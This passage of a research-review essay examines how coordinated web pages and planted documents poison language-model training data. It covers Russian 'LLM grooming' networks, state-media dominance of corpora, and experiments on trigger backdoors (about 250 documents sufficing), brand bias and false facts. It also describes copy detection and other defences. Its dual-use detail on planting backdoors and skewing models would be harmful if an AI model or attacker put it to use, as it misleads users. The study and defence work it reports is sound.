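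The two political texts that the model reproduced both came from broadcasters publishing under their own names. DFRLab found no trace of the pages from Doppelgänger, which is known for imitating Western news outlets. This is weak evidence that false identities do not work. DFRLab takes the result as evidence that a page in Common Crawl may never reach a model's training data, and Meta does run its own deduplication and quality scoring. But models can recite only a small part of what they train on, mostly passages that occur many times. Llama may have trained on the RRN pages without memorising their wording, and a model can pick up a claim without being able to quote any page that makes it. The RT article may also have circulated on other sites, which would make it easier to memorise.

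DFRLab acknowledges further limits. The model's data ends in December 2023, so it was already roughly two generations behind the best systems in April 2026. DFRLab chose it because companies rarely publish large models in this raw state. Completing texts also cannot reveal exactly what a model was trained on. Given these limits, DFRLab's statement that the training data of language models "has already been compromised" is fair for the RT article and the press release. Its forecast that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers goes further than the audit, which followed those pages only as far as the archive. DFRLab supports the concern with the finding about 250 documents, but that experiment taught models a response to a phrase that had no competing use. Many of the Pravda network's claims are contested, and honest pages discuss them too.

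The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, calls the tactic "LLM grooming". Its post *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* defines this as mass-producing and duplicating false narratives online to manipulate the output of language models. The group inferred this aim partly because the sites were so awkward for human readers that people did not seem to be the intended audience. CheckFirst mentions other researchers who think chatbots cite such sites simply because nobody else has written about the subject.

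The evidence of intent is more direct for another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom, in *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* ("Russia tried to teach chatbots to promote its narratives"), summarises a Bloomberg report on 73 leaked documents. They include plans for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms, and for reference sites that resemble Wikipedia. Bloomberg found three such sites, which their hosting company later blocked. The documents show what the agency proposed, but it may have achieved much less.

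### Influence without fake identities

In Douceur's network, an attacker succeeds by reaching a fixed number, such as the $q$ identities that must vouch for a newcomer. A corpus has no such threshold. Each additional page moves the model a little further toward a claim, while pages that contradict the claim have the opposite effect. So an attacker cannot know in advance how many pages will be enough, and developers have no fixed number to keep attackers below.

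It is also hard to define a fair share of a web corpus. In a peer-to-peer network, each correct entity presents a single identity, so it's clear when one party has more than its share. On the web, honest publishers have as many pages as they have things to publish. Li and colleagues found 6.35 million English pages in FineWeb from British public media, which include the BBC. Nobody has worked out how many pages the BBC should have compared with an individual blogger.

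An entity with enough money can therefore flood a corpus under its own name. Li and colleagues counted 8.26 million English-language pages from Russian state media that had passed FineWeb's filters. That total includes repeated captures, but it is about 200 times the number of Pravda pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl. They also compared 215,984 English articles from Russian state-controlled outlets with 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, and sorted the factual statements in them into 1,476 topics. More than 1,100 topics contained statements from the Russian side only, and in most topics about Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95% to 99% of the statements. State media of all countries made up only 0.19% of FineWeb's pages in 2025, but a model learns about the Kerch Strait Bridge mainly from the pages that discuss it.

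In China, separate, genuine newspapers can print text from a single author, the state. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus, with texts that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, the comparison set contained 530,694 newspaper articles traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX, which was 41 times the figure for Chinese Wikipedia. The share was up to 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. After additional training on such material, an open model answered questions about Chinese politics more favourably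 to the government.

Each of those newspapers is a real organisation with its own staff and readers. Verifying each newspaper's publisher would not solve the problem, because the verified publishers would still print the same script. In Douceur's terms, the identities belong to separate entities but all repeat one entity's message.

Honest sites copy one another too. Newspapers print reports from news agencies, and fans copy Wikipedia articles onto their own sites. A search for Sybils based on repeated text will find a lot of innocent repetition, probably more than propaganda.

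The balance can also shift because honest publishers leave. Among the English state media pages that Li and colleagues identified, the share from outlets under editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They attribute the final jump, most of which came after mid-2024, to publishers telling crawlers to stay away. The number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold, while the number from controlled outlets changed much less. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) similarly concludes that uneven blocking across news sites may tilt training data towards low-quality or polarised content. A peer-to-peer network would have the same problem if its honest members left and its hostile ones stayed, but its members would notice the departures, whereas a developer sees only the pages that the crawler collected.

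### An authority that cannot see the entities

Unlike Douceur's network, a training corpus has a central authority. The developer alone decides what goes in and can exclude an entire domain with one line in a blocklist. But a domain name rarely reveals who runs it or whether the same people run a hundred others, so the developer lacks the knowledge that makes a central authority useful.

Developers can exclude sites that investigators have already traced to an operator. VIGINUM linked the Pravda sites to TigerWeb, the EU imposed sanctions on the company in July 2025, and CheckFirst publishes data on each site. A developer could remove the network from its next corpus in an afternoon. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a report commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that rates news sites, suggests a similar approach, with a regularly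 updated list of sites that investigators have attributed to hostile states. In the report's test of chatbots that search the web while they answer, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from sites aligned with the Kremlin in about seven in ten of the answers that GDI counted. This result reflects what the chatbots found online, not what was in their training data. An exclusion list might work for both search and training data, but it covers only the sites that someone has already traced, and the operator of a listed site can register a new domain.

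Comments need other measures, because blocking the domain removes an honest site along with the comment. Graf and colleagues propose that extraction tools strip comments or filter them separately from the main text. Developers could also give less weight to pages that accept posts without an account, or compare successive snapshots of a page and treat newly added comments with suspicion. These measures don't require knowing who wrote a comment, but because they are based on where the text appeared, they also penalize honest commenters.

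The ownership of state media is public, but deciding which outlets to exclude is hard. Li and colleagues labelled outlets using State Media Monitor, a database that rates them by how far a government controls them. By its 2025 ratings, 58.3% of the American state media pages in their English data came from controlled outlets. A year earlier the figure would have been zero, because the database had since moved one organisation, the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. A developer who excluded every outlet rated as controlled would have dropped millions of old Voice of America pages because of a change made after they were published.

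Excluding sources hurts a corpus most in languages with little text online. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, and more than half of those come from controlled outlets. Excluding the controlled outlets would remove about a tenth of the Uyghur data.

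## How many planted documents does it take to change a model?

If a training corpus works like a vote, an attacker has to outnumber the honest sources. A simple formula shows where that idea should hold. Suppose that $p$ planted documents and $h$ honest ones complete the same sentence in different ways. A model that exactly reproduced the frequencies in its training text would choose the planted version with probability

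$$\frac{p}{p + h}$$

Against 1,000 honest pages, the attacker needs more than 1,000 of his own to make his version the more likely one. If no honest page contains the sentence, $h$ is 0 and the planted version is more likely however small $p$ is. The formula does not include the billions of documents on other subjects. Real models follow it only roughly, but experiments do give very different results for phrases that only the attacker uses than for claims that honest pages contest.

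### Triggers that only the attacker uses

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on text of which 0.1% was planted. Three of their four attacks used a trigger phrase meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat its own prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model's comparisons between products or between facts. The researchers then turned the models into chatbots by training them further on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers, a stage called post-training. All the attacks except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect afterwards. The gibberish attack lasted even when the planted share was 0.001%.

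These models all trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so cutting the planted share to a tenth also cut the number of planted documents to a tenth, and the experiment could not show which of the two mattered. The difference is important for large models. If the share mattered, an attacker who wanted 0.1% of a 20-trillion-token corpus would have to write 20 billion tokens.

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the training text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each standard run used 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so they trained the largest models on 260 billion tokens and the smallest on 12 billion. They placed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random points in the text. They also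 trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

The backdoor test had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger phrase at the end. It measured gibberish by perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the probability that a model gives to the average token. A rise of 50 after the trigger already means visibly worse text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 planted documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

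Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, took part in the study and published charts of how the backdoor developed during training. In the models with 600 million parameters, the gibberish appeared after about 150 to 250 planted documents, whether they were trained on half the standard amount of clean text, the standard amount or twice that. In the two largest sizes, it appeared after about 100 to 125. Larger models may need slightly fewer planted documents, although the backdoor never developed in runs with only 100.

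Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects of model size offset each other. Larger models read more clean text, which could dilute the planted documents, but they also need fewer examples to learn. The dilution seems to have been weak, because varying the amount of clean text for a model of a given size hardly changed when the backdoor appeared. This is unsurprising, since clean text almost never contains the trigger phrase and so cannot teach the model a different way to continue after it.

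The formula does not explain why 100 documents fail. Each document changes the parameters only slightly, so a model needs a minimum number of adjustments before it picks up a new behaviour. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more planted documents when many fell into the same batch, since the training program makes only one adjustment per batch. They suspect that the attack's success depends on the number of separate adjustments, but have not confirmed it.

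That experiment used a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, from its halfway point with planted text mixed in. Again, success depended on the number of planted documents the model had read, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the text. The pattern also held when they further trained a finished chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

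Training on clean text weakens a backdoor, presumably because training on any subject adjusts the same parameters. After the Pythia models had learned to switch languages almost every time, the researchers continued training them on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the planted documents had been spread over the batches, but three comparisons were too few to show why. In the main experiment, the planted documents were scattered through the whole run, so new ones kept appearing while the clean text weakened the effect of earlier ones. An attacker whose pages all appeared early in training would have less success.

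Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training. They call the earlier evidence inconclusive, partly because Zhang and colleagues trained their largest models on less text than is usual for models of that size.

An attacker who wants a backdoor therefore does not have to outnumber anyone, and all 250 documents can come from one website under one name. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could make that page longer. It thinks attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their text into the corpus. Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment on a random page has a 0.13% chance of being included. False identities can help an attacker get past sites that block spammers, but an attacker doesn't need them to outnumber honest contributors, because clean documents don't cancel out the planted ones.

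### Preferences between rival brands

An attacker who wants a model to recommend a product competes with other pages that discuss it. Graf and colleagues tested this with three pairs of rivals: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one side, on grounds such as safety, cost or comfort. They planted 40 in the training text and kept 20 for testing. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped.

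The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on web pages from Dolma 3, with 40 tokens of text per parameter. Without planted text, they scored between 52% and 55%, close to chance. The table gives the change in score in percentage points. The number of planted tokens is the planted share multiplied by the size of each model's training text.

| Parameters | Planted tokens at a 0.001% share | Change at 0.001% | Change at 0.1% | Change at 0.1%, after instruction tuning |
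|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000 | +3.0 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | 60,000 | +4.7 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | 104,000 | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | 284,000 | +11.1 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 520,000 | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At the highest rate, the largest model moved by 19 points, and with a hundredth of the planted text it still moved by 11. At the lowest rate, larger models moved more, but they also trained on more planted tokens, which seems to explain much of the difference. The smallest model, at a 0.01% share, trained on about 260,000 planted tokens and moved by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model trained on about as many at a tenth of that share and moved by 11.1. The match is loose elsewhere. About 600,000 planted tokens moved the 150-million-parameter model by 16 points, while 520,000 moved the largest by only 11.2.

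These results look more like the backdoor experiments than like an election, probably because few honest pages counter the planted ones. Many pages discuss Citroën or Renault, but probably few compare the two directly, and the clean models' scores show that those few favour neither brand. Graf and colleagues did not count these comparisons. A backdoor trigger can have a complete effect, but here, even at the highest rate, no model chose the favoured brand more than 74% of the time.

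Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example conversations, removed most of the shift. The smallest model kept about 40% of it and the largest less than 15%. Each score is based on 20 test answers for each of three brand pairs, so the 2.6 points left in the largest model could be chance. The format of the planted text also mattered. Plain questions and answers without labels such as "User" and "Assistant" moved the largest model by 18.2 points before instruction tuning and by −0.3 afterwards.

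Zhang and colleagues had found that such shifts last. They used 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, always planting the wrong answer to the factual ones. After post-training, their 7-billion-parameter model still answered that Texas is smaller than California. Their planted text was formatted as chats and made up 0.1% of the training text, the same as Graf and colleagues' highest rate. But the two experiments used different models, post-training data and numbers of comparisons, so it isn't clear why the effect lasted in one and mostly faded in the other.

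### Facts that honest pages contradict

The formula applies most directly to facts that appear in the training text in both a true and a false version. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) took pretrained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and trained them further on statements of 52 facts, such as the capital of France. A fixed share of these statements was false.

When 10% of the statements were false, 5% to 9% of the models' answers were false too. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the statements were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. Usually, another 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither the true nor the false version. Excluding those, roughly 7% to 14% of answers were false when 10% of the statements were, and 36% to 51% when half were, which is close to what the formula predicts. Larger models were no more resistant, and the largest gave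 the most false answers under the heaviest poisoning, about 64%.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, also trained finished models further, on the capitals of 43 countries. For the two smallest models, the text contained 465 true statements about each country. The researchers added false statements about eleven countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". With 500 false statements per country, each of these two models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. With 1,000, both preferred the false one every time. Six other models, the largest with 48 billion parameters, preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of tests with 1,000 false statements per country. Because the test measures only which answer a model finds likelier, the result should flip once false statements outnumber true ones, and it did at about that point.

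Models that preferred a false answer did not use it consistently. Tian and Rizoiu built a guessing game in which a fixed program picks one of eight cities based on the model's yes-or-no answers to questions like "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?". Models trained on 1,000 false statements per country led the program to the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games, compared with 0.3% to 6.9% for models trained on true statements. Repeating one sentence changed how a model completed that sentence far more than how it answered other questions about the same fact.

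Clean text on other subjects did not undo the poisoning. When Tian and Rizoiu continued training poisoned models on text that left out the affected countries, the models gave the false city on 146 of 165 test prompts, up from 121. Training on true statements about the same countries did restore the right answers. But in one version of the experiment, where false statements had replaced all the true ones, models that had recovered the right answers still picked the correct city in only 10.8% of games, slightly worse than guessing. Unlike the false city answers, the German-speaking backdoor faded after training on clean text that never mentioned its trigger, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say why.

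Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation. In January 2020, posts on Facebook claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's bushfires. The police had in fact charged 24 people over fires they allegedly lit deliberately, and had taken some form of legal action, including cautions, against 183. The researchers trained small models on text that included 100 passages based on these posts, which made up 1.76% of the total. When asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, these models asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the figure 183, so a developer who searched for that number would have missed the other eight.

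All these models had already learned the truth before they were trained on falsehoods. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) instead trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the probability a model gave the correct solution as a share of the total it gave that solution and every wrong one his program could have generated. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

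When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, while smaller models showed no preference for the truth. When the errors all followed one false rule, the score stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and most of the gap to 50% came from the false solutions being slightly shorter. The truth had no advantage over a consistent falsehood that appeared equally often. The one exception was a false rule that spoiled only the first step of a calculation, which lost slightly to the truth for reasons Krestnikov cannot explain. His work is a single-author preprint on artificial mathematics, but it matters for Sybil attacks because pages written by one entity can easily repeat the same false claim, while independent people tend to make different mistakes.

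Medicine is a more realistic test because planted claims must compete with a large honest literature. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted false medical information in The Pile, an open corpus, and trained models on the result. Blinded clinical reviewers then judged how harmful the models' output was. According to AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, the study showed that even a small amount of misinformation can produce harmful models. AMPLYFI, a market-intelligence company, puts the amount at 0.001% of the training data in its article *Data Poisoning* (2025).

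That percentage is a share of the whole corpus, so it is a poor guide to how many honest pages the planted ones had to compete with. According to the supplement to the medical study, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are the most common medical concepts in The Pile, while the names of specific medications are among the rarest. An attacker who lies about an obscure drug therefore competes with far fewer honest pages than one who lies about strokes. Most of the medical mentions come from PubMed, an archive of biomedical papers and abstracts, where an outsider cannot simply post a page.

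### Sizes and ratios that nobody has tested

The largest model Souly and colleagues tested read 260 billion tokens. The model in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* read about 80 times as many, so 250 planted documents would make up 0.000002% of its training text. The number of planted documents needed held steady while the standard amount of text grew by a factor of more than 20, which makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that the pattern would suddenly fail at larger sizes. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern continues for larger models or for more harmful behaviours. Gibberish is easy to teach, and an attack by Zhang and colleagues that aimed at harmful requests did not survive post-training even when planted documents made up 0.1% of the text.

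For contested facts, the gap between experiments and real training data is wider. Churina and colleagues tested no share of false statements below one in ten. Tian and Rizoiu call their tests high-exposure experiments, because false statements filled 21% to 35% of the training text. On a well-covered subject, honest pages may outnumber planted ones by thousands to one. If the formula held at such low shares, 250 planted pages against 100,000 honest ones would give the false version a probability of 0.25%, and the attack would have little effect. No experiment has checked this. A proper test would have to count the honest pages on a claim in ordinary web text, plant a much smaller number of false ones, train a large model from scratch, and put it through post-training before asking about the claim.

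Until someone does that, subjects with few honest pages seem most at risk. Crimea is one of them, based on Li and colleagues' comparison of Russian and Ukrainian state media. On such subjects, an attacker may need only a handful of pages to outnumber the other side, or may already outnumber it.

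## When does agreement among many pages count as evidence, and do models know the difference?

Outnumbering the honest pages on a subject helps an attacker only if the model is more likely to accept a claim when more pages make it. Giving weight to numbers in this way is sometimes reasonable. If ten people look into a claim separately and all confirm it, a reader who knows nothing else has good reason to believe it, but ten pages by one person give the reader only one opinion. Philosophers have worked out how an ideal reader, who reasons correctly from everything he knows, should treat the cases in between, and their answers give a standard for judging models.

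### When a second voice adds something

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked what a layperson should believe when two experts disagree and other experts take sides. He describes two cases where counting the experts on each side fails. In one, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes. In the other, a listener hears the same rumour from four people, none of whom checked it. The followers and the later rumour-spreaders add no evidence, however reliable they are. The followers are right exactly as often as the guru because they share his beliefs, so checking their past record would not reveal that they only repeat his views.

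Goldman's proof uses Bayes' rule. Evidence changes the odds of a claim according to how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Let $H$ be the claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two people's assertions of it. Together the assertions multiply the odds of $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \neg H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}$$

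The first fraction on the right measures the evidence from the first person's assertion alone, and the second measures what the other person's agreement adds. A blind follower asserts the claim whenever the first person does, so the second fraction is 1/1 and he adds nothing. A blogger who reposts 40% of a news site's stories, chosen without regard to whether they are true, also adds nothing, because the fraction is 0.4/0.4. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if, once the first person has asserted the claim, the second is more likely to agree when it is true than when it is false.

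A second person's agreement can add evidence in two ways. He may have a separate route to the facts, as another eyewitness does. Or he may start from what the first person said, look for reasons to doubt it, and agree only after those reasons fail. Sources that agree in either of these ways can outweigh a much larger group that doesn't. For example, Goldman argues that creationists would not become more believable than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on a few opinion leaders.

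The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a reader with no evidence either way may assume that sources are independent. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field often get their views from the same third party even when they don't influence each other. Pollock's assumption is even harder to defend for web pages, because many honest newspapers print the same news agency report.

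Goldman also criticises a 1981 model by Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner, which gives some positive weight to anyone whose opinion is better than a random guess. In that model, each additional clone of the guru moves opinion further towards the guru's view. Pretraining has a similar effect, since every web page kept after curation moves the model towards that page's text.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that dependent opinions often do add evidence. Zach Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, discusses her argument using the example of a student who cheats in a logic exam by looking at three classmates' answers. Anna has one answer. Beth and Chad have the opposite one, but Chad copied his from Beth. According to Lackey, the value of Chad's agreement depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's answer first, his agreement supports it. If he only considered whether Beth was good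 at logic, his agreement is still a second opinion about Beth. If he copied blindly, Lackey accepts that he adds nothing, but she attributes this to his irrationality and sees no need for a general principle about dependence.

In the first two cases, Goldman's condition leads to Lackey's conclusion. Suppose a copier who checks would catch half of all false claims. He always agrees if the claim is true and agrees half the time if it is false, so his agreement doubles the odds that it is true. They do disagree about whether anyone needs the principle, and Barnett defends it with a case in which everybody behaves rationally.

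In one thought experiment, millions of people can tell a chicken's sex from the way it struts, and one woman, Dawn, can tell from the way it moves its head. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If the millions judge a chicken male and Dawn judges it female, an onlooker who knows all this should consider male and female equally likely. The millions all had to reach the same verdict, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's verdict, even if they have never met or influenced each other. Barnett concludes that the weight of agreement depends on whether an observer could have predicted it in advance. In the exam example, Chad's opinion depends completely on Beth's if an observer who learns hers can predict his with certainty.

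Barnett's case shows that dependence and fake identity are different things. If a thousand real people put the same question to the same chatbot and each publishes its answer, the web gains a thousand pages from a thousand entities but hardly more than one opinion. Conversely, a weather service that publishes readings from a hundred stations is one entity providing a hundred partly independent observations. So a developer who managed to count entities would still have only a rough substitute for the number of independent sources of evidence. For Sybils the two counts are the same, because whoever runs them decides in advance what they will all assert.

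### Ten pages from one author

Readers rarely know whether web pages are independent, and even a slight suspicion that they are not greatly weakens the evidence from their agreement. Suppose an honest page on a subject asserts a claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. Each independent page that asserts the claim then multiplies the odds of the claim by 3, so a reader who starts from even odds and finds ten such pages should arrive at odds of $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1.

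Now add a 1% chance that one author wrote all the pages and would have asserted the claim whether or not it was true. With $n$ pages in agreement, the odds become

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.6^n + 0.01}{0.99 \times 0.2^n + 0.01}$$

| Pages that all assert the claim | Odds if they are certainly independent | Odds with a 1% chance of a single author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
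| 3 | 27 to 1 | 12.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 8.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 1.004 to 1 |

The evidence for the claim is strongest at three agreeing pages, and ten are weaker evidence than one. Even when the claim is true, ten honest pages would all assert it only 0.6% of the time, while a single author writing all ten would do so every time. The probability that one author wrote all the pages therefore rises from 1% to about 8% after three pages and 77% after ten.

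A reader who finds nine pages that assert the claim and one that contradicts it is better off, with odds of about 9,800 to 1, because the dissenting page rules out an author who always asserts the claim. An attacker who understood this could write a dissenting page himself, or leave it to chance which of his pages dissent. Barnett gives an example of the second trick, in which Chad rolls a die before each answer, writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he rolls a six, and copies her otherwise. Nobody can predict Chad's answers with certainty, and they are usually right if Beth's are, but someone who has already seen hers learns only how the die fell from his.

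The drop after three pages depends on the probabilities in the example. If honest pages assert a true claim 99% of the time, as they might with the capital of France, a reader should expect them all to agree, and ten pages give odds of about 90 to 1. Whatever the probabilities, the top of the fraction is at most 1 and the bottom is at least $s$, the chance that a single author wrote everything, so agreement alone can multiply the odds by at most $1/s$. If $s$ is 1%, the limit is 100.

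Reducing the suspicion to one in a million helps, but with the original figures of 0.6 and 0.2, the odds still peak at nearly 6,700 to 1 with nine pages and fall to about 38 to 1 with twenty. To do better, the reader needs information about the claim itself or about who wrote the pages.

The example simplifies the web by assuming that the suspicious author writes either all the pages or none. In practice, an attacker writes some of them and honest people write the rest, and the reader has to work out which pages come from the same author.

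### Finding copies by their mistakes

Computer scientists met this problem when merging databases that contradicted each other. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Equille and Divesh Srivastava proposed detecting copying by the mistakes that sources share. Two careful sources will agree on most right answers without copying, but a shared wrong answer is a much stronger sign of copying because there are usually many ways to be wrong.

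Suppose that two sources answer the same questions, that each gets 20% of them wrong, and that every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. Suppose also that a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source and works out the rest for itself. For any one question, the possible results are these:

| Result | If the sources are independent | If one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
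|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 64% | 76.8% | × 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16.1% | × 40 |
| Different answers | 35.6% | 7.1% | × 0.2 |

One shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying than a dozen shared correct answers. But almost all pairs of web pages are unrelated, so the initial probability of copying should be very low. If one pair in a million involves copying, a single shared mistake raises the probability to only about 1 in 25,000, and it takes four shared mistakes to make copying more likely than not.

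Dong and her co-authors don't know in advance which answers are wrong, so they work in a loop. They guess the true answers by a vote, estimate from the shared mistakes which sources copy, reduce the weight of the copiers' votes, and repeat until the results settle.

Dong's method has an advantage against a Sybil attack over the deduplication in a pipeline like Dolma 3's, which an attacker can defeat by rephrasing. It compares answers, so rewording can't hide that forty sites give the same wrong date. It also discounts honest copying, rightly, because a newspaper that reprints an agency's error has no more evidence than the agency.

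The method works best on sources that answer many of the same questions, which whole websites may do but single pages seldom do. If an attacker's sites reprint accurate news and share only one lie, that lie is the only evidence of copying. If Sybils outnumber the honest sources on most questions at the start, they win the first vote, and honest sources that agree with each other can then look like the copiers. Popular misconceptions can also mislead the method, because it assumes that independent sources rarely make the same mistake. Finally, somebody would have to turn billions of pages of prose into lists of answers, a step that Dolma 3's pipeline does not include.

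### Agreement in training

Pretraining makes no such comparison. Models could still discount coordinated falsehoods indirectly, if they learned true claims more readily than false ones or gave more weight to some kinds of text than others. Experiments have tested both possibilities.

In Krestnikov's experiments on mathematical problems, correct and wrong solutions were equally common in the training data. An 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when the wrong ones contained random errors, but showed no preference for it when the wrong ones all followed one consistent false rule.

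He also tested what happens when wrong solutions outnumber correct ones, by presenting each correct solution alongside one, two or four different random errors. The first figure is a little below 59.0% because this test used a looser selection of problems than the main one.

| Wrong solutions for each correct one | Correct share if the model copied frequencies | Correct share measured |
|---|---|---|
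| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

When wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones four to one, the correct solution kept 36.1% of the probability and the wrong ones shared the rest. Its advantage over frequency matching grew from 6 points to 16, but part of the growth came from differences in solution length, and Krestnikov claims only that the advantage did not shrink. Each ratio was tested with two training runs.

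The errors that outnumbered the correct solutions all differed from one another, as the mistakes of independent people would. A consistent false rule was much more effective at misleading the model. When the rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model assigned a higher probability to the false solution than to the correct one in 72% of comparisons. When it supplied 80%, the model did so in 90% of comparisons.

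The earlier version of Krestnikov's paper argued, more hopefully, that models favour the truth because one true system takes less information to describe than a collection of unrelated errors. His main evidence was an experiment in which he replaced one false rule with two and picked one of them at random for each problem. The smallest model then assigned the correct solution a higher probability than the false one in 79% of comparisons, up from 47%.

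Krestnikov has since withdrawn that evidence. If half the solutions are correct and the rest divide evenly between two false rules, a model that copies frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each false one 25%. The correct solution is then more probable than either false one in a pairwise comparison, even though the model has no bias towards the truth. When he compared the correct solution with all the false ones combined, its share of the probability was 47.9% with one false rule and 47.8% with two.

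This arithmetic partly explains why Sybil attacks work. A chatbot tends to give its most probable answer, so it can answer correctly even when the true answer has well under half of the probability, as long as the rest is spread over many different wrong answers. Sybils that all tell the same lie concentrate that probability on one wrong answer. Krestnikov trained 86-million-parameter models on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, then had them write their own solutions to 500 test problems. Models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of the problems, while those trained on one false rule solved 35.5%.

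The pattern held in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the correct share stayed between 54% and 57% against random errors and within a point of 50% against errors that followed a single rule. The share fell to between 43% and 45% when the corpus contained several false answers and a visible digit in the problem determined which one appeared. Krestnikov could not tell whether the model had learned the pattern of the false answers or had only become less sure of the arithmetic.

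He also tested ordinary prose by making consistent substitutions in Wikipedia paragraphs, such as replacing France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo. Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs assigned the original a higher probability in only 46% to 49% of comparisons. The altered paragraphs were longer, and he could not fully correct for length in this test.

The style of a text can also affect which of two conflicting claims a model favors. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two biographies with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. For each person, they wrote five texts presenting one biography in the style of a newspaper and five presenting the other in the style of a novel. They then further trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023,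 on these texts. The model gave the newspaper's version the higher probability in 63.9% of tests. It also favored newspaper style over social media style in 60.7% of tests, and correct spelling over misspelling in 59.5%. The preference for newspapers over novels persisted even when the test sentences imitated a novel.

A preference like this is a poor defence, because anyone can ask a chatbot for clean newspaper prose. Li, Cao and colleagues suspected that models acquire such preferences by learning to favour kinds of text that usually agree with the rest of the training data, and tested this with invented newspapers. For some of the people in the data, two newspapers gave contradictory facts, and additional texts without any source supported one newspaper or the other. For the remaining people, there were only the two newspapers' versions. When the additional texts mostly agreed with one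 newspaper, the model also favoured its version of the facts about the remaining people. When they supported both equally, the model had almost no preference. The same method reversed the preference for newspaper style when nine in ten of the additional texts agreed with the novels.

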